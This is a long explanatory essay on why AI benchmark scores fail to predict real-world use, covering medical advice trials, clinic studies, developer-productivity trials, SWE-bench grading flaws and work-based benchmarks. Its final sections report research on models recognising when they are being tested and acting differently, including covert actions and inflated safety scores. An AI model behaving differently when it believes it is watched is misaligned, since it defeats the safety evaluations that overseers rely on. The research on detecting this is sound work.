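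Published results are probably better than typical ones, because companies choose what to report. Even if a company reported every launch, the measured gains would tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a new model raises bookings by 0.1%, and the experiment measures this with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the company launches the model only when the measured gain is statistically significant, that gain must be at least about 0.2%, or twice the true gain. Failures are published less often, and outsiders can usually document one only if they have the records, as the Michigan researchers did. The published cases can therefore show how benchmark results fail to carry over to deployment, but not how often.

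## Trials in which people use the model

Many deployed language models only advise a person, who decides what to ask and whether to follow the answer. Testing the model alone leaves out both decisions, because the test's makers write the question, usually including every relevant fact, and score the model's answer. Real users leave facts out, misread replies and change how they work once they have the tool. A model can therefore respond correctly to what its users tell it without helping them.

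### The case for testing with prospective users

In 2020, de Vries and colleagues described an ideal study of language interfaces, systems that people instruct in ordinary words to do things like book a flight or search a database. Researchers first find people who would benefit from such an interface for a particular task. They record these people talking to a "wizard", a human who plays the part of the unbuilt system and translates requests into commands. They then train a model on the recordings, let the same kind of people use it, and compare how satisfied they are with the model and with an existing interface.

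The procedure is expensive, and de Vries and colleagues listed five common ways in which benchmarks depart from it.

| Departure | Example | Difference from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic language | BabyAI, in which a grammar generates commands about doors and keys | The vocabulary is only a few dozen words |
| Artificial task | Room2Room, in which a robot follows directions to a random spot | Owners would ask a robot to fetch something, not tell it where to turn |
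| No prospective users | Spider, for which 11 computer science students wrote database questions | The students did not need the answers, and some questions name the database's columns |
| Scripts | MultiWOZ, in which people book hotels and restaurants from written prompts | Some people copied the prompt, and no search takes more than two attempts |
| Single questions | MS MARCO, taken from search engine logs | Users cannot ask follow-up questions |

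The third departure had a measurable effect on VQA, a dataset of questions that sighted people wrote to stump a robot. VizWiz collected questions that blind people asked about photographs they took with their phones. About a fifth of the questions required reading text, and many photographs were too poor to answer from. Models built for VQA struggled on VizWiz.

Testing a dialogue system one turn at a time can also hide problems. Developers often do this by giving the system a correct record of the conversation so far, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In real use, a person who gets a wrong answer will try to correct it, and the conversation then departs from the test data. If a system gets 95% of turns right and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 40% of ten-turn conversations. The turn-by-turn score does not measure how many of those conversations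 still end well.

De Vries and colleagues accepted that artificial tasks are useful for trying out new ideas, and suggested starting with small, realistic test sets while still training on cheaper data. They argued mostly from examples and did not measure how much a model's score falls when people use it.

### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 after a 2025 preprint titled *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct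 answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

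People using a model named a relevant condition less often than the control group, which did so about 47% of the time, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show why accuracy fell. Many participants began with only some of the symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

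A rough calculation shows why a better model might not have helped much. Let $a$ be the chance that a user supplies enough facts, $m$ the chance that the model is right when it has them, and $u$ the chance that the user takes up a correct answer. If users cannot find the answer in any other way, their success rate is

$$a \times m \times u.$$

With $a = 0.7$, $m = 0.95$ and $u = 0.5$, which roughly match the trial, the result is 33%. A benchmark of medical knowledge measures only $m$, and a perfect model ($m = 1$) would raise the result to 35%. An interface that raised $u$ to 0.8 would bring it to 53%.

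Bean and colleagues also tested having a second language model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. This is probably because a language model describes its symptoms more completely than a person does and reads the whole reply.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The three models are also old now. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms could recover much of the first loss, but the user would still have to recognise and accept the right answer.

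### Clinicians with an assistant in Nairobi

AI Consult, a tool that the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health built on GPT-4o, avoids some of these problems because its users do not have to ask it anything. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in almost 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access. Independent doctors, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 29% of their visits had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% in the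 other group, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

This result depended on more than a capable model. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as those who could not see them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Replies also slowed when many clinicians used the system at once. After engineers cut the delay to under three seconds and managers began coaching staff, the share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%, against 40% in the group that could not see the warnings. Penda had already decided that quick replies mattered more than the better performance of slower reasoning models. A buyer who chose by medical benchmark scores could have picked a model so slow that clinicians would ignore it.

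Clinicians also seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. In the group with the tool, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. Testing the model alone could not detect this change in how clinicians worked.

Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They judged written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

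A later trial in the same network, by a largely different team, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

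Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, which may be one reason the effect on patients was small. Another possible reason is that most patients recover anyway. With failure rates near 2%, detecting a modest benefit could take more than 100,000 patients.

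### Simulated cases without a user

Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes as a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

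These tests are more realistic than exam questions because the system and the physicians don't get all the facts at the start and have to ask questions and order medical tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint behind the study, describes a "Gatekeeper" program that answers from the published case and generates plausible results for tests the case does not mention. By contrast, the Oxford participants often left out symptoms they had in front of them.

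The study also tested the doctors individually. It shows that MAI-DxO is much better than a generalist working alone at finding the diagnosis in a documented case. Hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, who did not take part. A hospital that bought the system would probably have doctors use it, but the study did not measure how often they would accept its diagnosis or what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

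### Experienced software developers

In medicine, a tool can fail to help because people don't take its advice. In software development, people may accept help that costs them more time than it saves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the relative change in working time,

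$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1.$$

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

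Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers also found signs that AI helped less because the developers already knew their projects well, and because the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions. In early tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

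*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one that used a more artificial task and found the opposite result. Freelance developers all wrote the same simple web server, and those with GitHub's AI assistant finished 56% faster, with the least experienced gaining most. Both results can be correct. The web server trial is more relevant to a company hiring juniors to write small new programs, and METR's to one maintaining a large old system.

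METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low.

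The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, a true saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four, the experiment measures a saving of only 7%. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

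Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's impressions, which were wrong even about the direction of the effect in the first trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide for a company buying today's tools.

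### Comparing the designs

| Study | Users | Randomised unit | Outcome | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public with written scenarios | Participant | Condition and course of action named | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| Microsoft AI | None | None | Expected diagnosis found | MAI-DxO |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians in real visits | Clinician | Errors found in notes | GPT-4o |
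| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians in real visits | Clinician | Treatment failure in 14 days | GPT-4o |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Task | Working time | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| METR, follow-up | 57 experienced developers | Task | Working time | Newer tools, including agents |

Randomising tasks lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without the model, so a small group can be enough. Randomising visits would have worked badly in the clinics, because clinicians who learn from the tool's warnings would carry that knowledge into visits without it. Randomising clinicians avoids this problem, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the 9,691 patients provide less information than 9,691 independent patients would.

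Most of these trials compared having a tool with having none, which does not help a buyer choose between tools. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lobentanzer also reviews, compared two products that listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%. Microsoft's DAX had no clear effect, although Microsoft had advertised that a version of it saved five minutes per visit. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured their willingness to use them as well as the quality of the notes.

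Results from trials with users also go out of date before researchers can publish them. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time GPT-4o was no longer a frontier model. They describe their results as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". Researchers can rerun simulated cases like Microsoft's on each new model, but for a new trial they have to recruit people again, and a control group that doesn't use AI becomes harder to find as AI spreads. If the Oxford team repeated its study now and let the control group use its usual sources, many of those people would probably ask a chatbot.

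## Comparing language-model benchmarks with real work

A buyer can compare a digit reader's test with the one job the reader does, but a language model has many uses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same model may draft a landlord's letter, explain a blood test to a patient and repair a bank's software. A benchmark can't represent all these deployments, and an average over them depends on the weight given to each.

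As with the two disease-screening models, the ranking can depend on the mix of tasks. A model that is better at programming but worse at writing may rank higher on a software company's tasks and lower on a publisher's. The makers of a general benchmark therefore have to choose whose tasks to represent. They can look at records of what people ask models to do, or at statistics on the work people do.

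### What people ask language models to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. According to a summary by the United Nations University, about 29% of use was practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan. Seeking information rose from 14% a year earlier to about 24%, while writing fell from 36% to about 24%. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. OpenAI classed 49% of messages as "Asking", in which people want advice or information rather than a finished product.

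In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from each conversation in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks. Explanations were the most common result at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Across all of Anthropic's products, computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of use, although they employ 4% of American workers.

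The same request can also be made under very different conditions. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a single human prompt. A test that gives the model one instruction and scores the result is much more like the Claude Code session. The mix of requests also changes over the year. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, requests about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

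Each of these records covers one company's customers, and outsiders can't easily sample from them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, while public datasets lean towards casual use. Most benchmark makers have no access to the population of real uses, so they would struggle to follow Brunswik's rule that experimenters should sample situations from a defined population.

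Usage records also leave out tasks that people don't give a model because they expect it to fail. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents said AI lacks judgement and management ability. A benchmark that copied the usage records would contain few management tasks, so it could not show whether the respondents were right.

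### How much of this work benchmarks cover

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared benchmarks with how people use language models. They started with a survey of Danish workers and checked their categories against more than four million Claude prompts, about half of which fell under the 100 most common tasks. They sorted these tasks by hand into six abilities, and some tasks needed more than one. Technical assistance was involved in 65.1% of this use, and reviewing work, such as checking an email for tone, in 58.9%. Summarising, generating text, finding information and structuring data were less common.

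The benchmarks that seven AI companies reported for their models covered only three of the six abilities: technical assistance, finding information and summarising. Miller and Tang searched further and found tests of writing, but no widely used test of reviewing work or structuring data, which left the second most common ability in their list without an established test. They sorted the tasks into abilities using their own judgement, and had to invent an example prompt for each task because they could not read the originals.

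*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked language models. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, whereas users wanted structured explanations and broader knowledge they could apply.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks with occupations in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and the activities they involve. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

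Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the catalogue's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous, because a job family counts as covered if even one task matches it. Coverage of some families was thin. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management. For legal work the figures were 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering 71% and 0.7%. Most tasks were in computing and mathematics, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because programming tasks are easy to state and check.

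Whether that is too much programming depends on the population the benchmark is meant to represent. It is too much for American employment, but a benchmark meant to represent Claude's users would also include a large share of programming. A law firm needs enough legal tasks to tell two models apart, and 0.3% of the total provides few, so a benchmark with the right proportions of every job would not help it.

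A test named after an occupation can also cover only a small part of the job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports an average score of 0.88 on its 114 items for economists, and states that they cover two of the ten relevant work activities. Across the occupations it lists, coverage ranges from one of eleven activities to four of thirteen. Few benchmarks publish such a figure, which a buyer could use to see how much of the job a high score leaves untested.

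### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Software is the best-covered field, and the one where researchers have compared benchmark results most closely with professional standards. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 2,294 tasks from the history of twelve open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer then submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code.

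Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains how the test works. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests $F$ failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem has gone. The Pass-to-Pass tests $P$ passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The result for one patch is

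$$\text{resolved} = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} \mathbf{1}[\text{the patch passes } t],$$

which is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 if it fails any. A model's score is its average over all tasks.

The inputs are about as realistic as stored data can be, since real users wrote the issues about real programs. The grading is less realistic, because it detects only mistakes that the tests cover. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February 2024, and the only new test checks that date. A patch that handles only that date would pass, but the program would crash again on 29 February 2028.

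Most developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks, or on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the original SWE-bench in October 2023. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%.

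Problems with the benchmark account for some of the remaining failures, and probably some of the successes too. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. A model that scores 95% fails 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It could have guessed the requirements that those tasks left out. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems, which suggests that the models had seen those problems in training.

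In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it later audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so correct patches fail. Others check too little, so incomplete patches pass, which experienced engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It did not rescore the models on only the sound tasks, so it is unclear whether the flaws change the ranking.

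### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

In open-source projects, a maintainer reviews a change before merging it, even if it passes the tests. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people.

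The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which the projects had all merged years before. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate, for example, would become 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

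Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not check. Such flaws can matter when choosing between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing patches in the sample, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

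METR does not regard the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally require. The gap between test scores and acceptance seemed to be growing, but the evidence was weak and disappeared when METR included only the leading models of each period.

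The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so the 24-point difference may not apply to current models. The difference was probably larger for bigger tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches for these larger tasks and found none that a project could merge without changes.

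Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *FrontierCode* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, describes a test that the AI company Cognition released in June with help from more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects. The test scores whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest subset with 13.4%, but it scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The two tests use different tasks, so the difference reflects harder problems as well as stricter grading.

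### Tests built from paid work

Most occupations have no equivalent of a software project's tests, so a benchmark of their work needs people to judge the results. Two 2025 benchmarks that used human judges produced very different scores.

OpenAI's GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues introduced, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The team chose occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied their own solutions. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's result with the professional's without knowing which was which. A model's usual score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged its work at least as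 good as the professional's.

The Remote Labor Index, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Many involve video, animation, architecture or product design, and half took more than 11 hours. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The team excluded projects that required conversation with the client.

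| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts' accounts of their own work | Completed freelance projects |
| Choice of work | Occupations with the highest total wages | Categories of online freelance work |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Standard | At least as good as one professional's result | Acceptable to a client |
| First leading score | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, the agent Manus |
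| Later score | 83%, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | None that is comparably recent |

The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% dates from October 2025 and is a poor guide to today's agents. But the two tests' first scores came out within weeks of each other, so progress between them cannot explain the 45-point difference. The kinds of work tested can explain much of it. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce easily, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need a finished animation or three-dimensional model. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an accounting firm, and the Remote Labor Index to a design studio.

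GDPval covers more of the labour market than any other benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined. Its 220 public tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families, while SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks cover three. Its tasks still aren't a random sample of professional work, because the experts chose which ones to write up and had to describe each one completely. A score of 83% therefore does not mean that a model can do 83% of a job. Professionals spend much of their time finding out what a client wants, which the task description already states.

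Benchmark designers can also choose tasks for reasons other than economic value. *JobBench* (2026) criticises GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for telling "a replacement story", and instead selects the tasks that experts would most like to delegate. That selection may be more useful to a company that wants to relieve its staff of tedious work, although the best-paid tasks are sometimes also the most unwelcome.

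### Large rewrites and automatic checking

Benchmarks can also underestimate what models achieve at work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. Sumner had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic, Claude's developer, had bought Bun in December 2025. Still, the project was far larger than the tasks in SWE-bench, whose sampled fixes averaged 17 lines. Scores on such short tasks could not have shown whether a project of this size was possible.

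Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's work from a single day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to rough estimates by three AI models. According to Michels and colleagues, agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week that contain no code written by people. These patches passed Stripe's own process, but the number that failed is unknown.

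Translating a program is a large task, but the result is unusually easy to check. The old version supplies the right answer for any input, so an agent can run both versions and compare the results. The compiler also rejects many mistakes immediately. Bun's existing tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they work on either version. Michels and colleagues argue that, across software tasks, whether the result can be verified matters more than how difficult the task is.

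Checking matters so much because it lets an agent try again. If an agent gets a step right with probability $p$ and a test catches every mistake, its chance of success within $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.5$, this is 50% for one attempt and about 97% for five. SWE-bench, as METR used it, measures something close to the success rate on a single attempt, so it underestimates an agent that can retry against good tests. The gain from retrying is usually smaller than the formula implies, because a model may repeat the same misunderstanding and its attempts are therefore not independent.

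The gain from retrying also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose 50% of an agent's attempts are right, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 40% are wrong and fail. If the agent retries until an attempt passes, its final answer will be right 50 times out of 60, or 83%, and allowing more attempts cannot raise that figure. Weak tests are common. Michels and colleagues cite an audit of 30 leading SWE-bench agents in which about one in five "solved" patches was wrong.

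Most of the uses in the ChatGPT and Claude records, such as tutoring or writing a letter to a landlord, have no automatic check, so a person has to read the result or accept it unread. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Checking software also takes time. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%.

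Neither SWE-bench nor GDPval subtracts the time people spend reviewing a model's output from the model's score. For work without an automatic check, a company can run a short trial and record how long staff take to review each model's output and how many mistakes they miss. If two models have the same score, the one whose mistakes are easier to spot may be worth much more.

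## Safety tests and behaviour after release

Before releasing a language model, developers also test it for behaviour that should almost never happen, such as lying to a user about the work it has finished. This behaviour is so rare that the choice of test inputs can determine whether any occurs. A coding benchmark, by contrast, can be useful even if it represents programmers' work only roughly, because a few hundred tasks usually include plenty of successes and failures.

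If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 messages, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen messages has about a 90% chance of not including a single case. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, there would still be about 1,000 cases daily.

A test can do much worse if its inputs are unlike those in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a condition that triggers bad behaviour and is rare in the test but common in deployment. Suppose the condition holds for a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a share $\delta$ of real ones, and the model misbehaves with probability $h$ when it holds and never otherwise. The chance that $n$ independent test inputs reveal nothing is

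$$(1-\varepsilon h)^n,$$

while the rate in use is $\delta h$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, $\delta$ = 5% and $h$ = 10%, a test of 10,000 inputs again has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but the model would misbehave in one of every 200 real messages. Reweighting would not help, because the test would contain only about one input of the relevant kind.

The triggering condition may be that nothing about a conversation suggests a test. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nearly all of them, $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and $\delta$ close to 1. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It can also make a model look less safe in tests than it is after release, since the model may take risks in a simulation if it infers that its actions have no consequences.

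### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from a benchmark or from real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. On transcripts of agents using tools, the best model's AUC was 0.95.

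Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live service. Its score for each transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The study has no human baseline, and its transcripts differ from Needham's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

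Li and colleagues also found two flaws in the earlier method. First, Needham's team had chosen its questions because they worked well for GPT-4.1, and using them for every model understated some models' AUC by up to 0.08. Second, the real transcripts came from a mixture of models. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, so a judge's score depended partly on which models' conversations it was given.

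A model can recognise a test even when its tasks are realistic. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 almost never identified SWE-bench and GDPval transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually did when asked where they came from. Both benchmarks base their tasks on real work but present them in a standard form.

These AUCs measure how well a model does when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The real conversations they used came from public collections, which probably don't match any company's traffic.

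### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the test the same. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered how often models complied with harmful requests by changing the models' internal activity. The paper also cites studies linking models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

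Researchers can't yet use a single measure of evaluation awareness to correct a safety score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that is good at spotting tests when asked may not be the one whose behaviour changes most.

An unrealistic test can also mislead when the model does not recognize it as a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. It also warns that testing a model through its basic programming interface misjudges its safety as an agent.

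In system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, developers report on whether the model recognises tests. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Claude Opus 4.7's card gave a rate of 9% for remarks about being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that such remarks were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. In another card from June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words. Counting remarks therefore misses some cases, so Anthropic added more detailed measurements.

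The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length. The rate can change during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

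### Replaying real conversations

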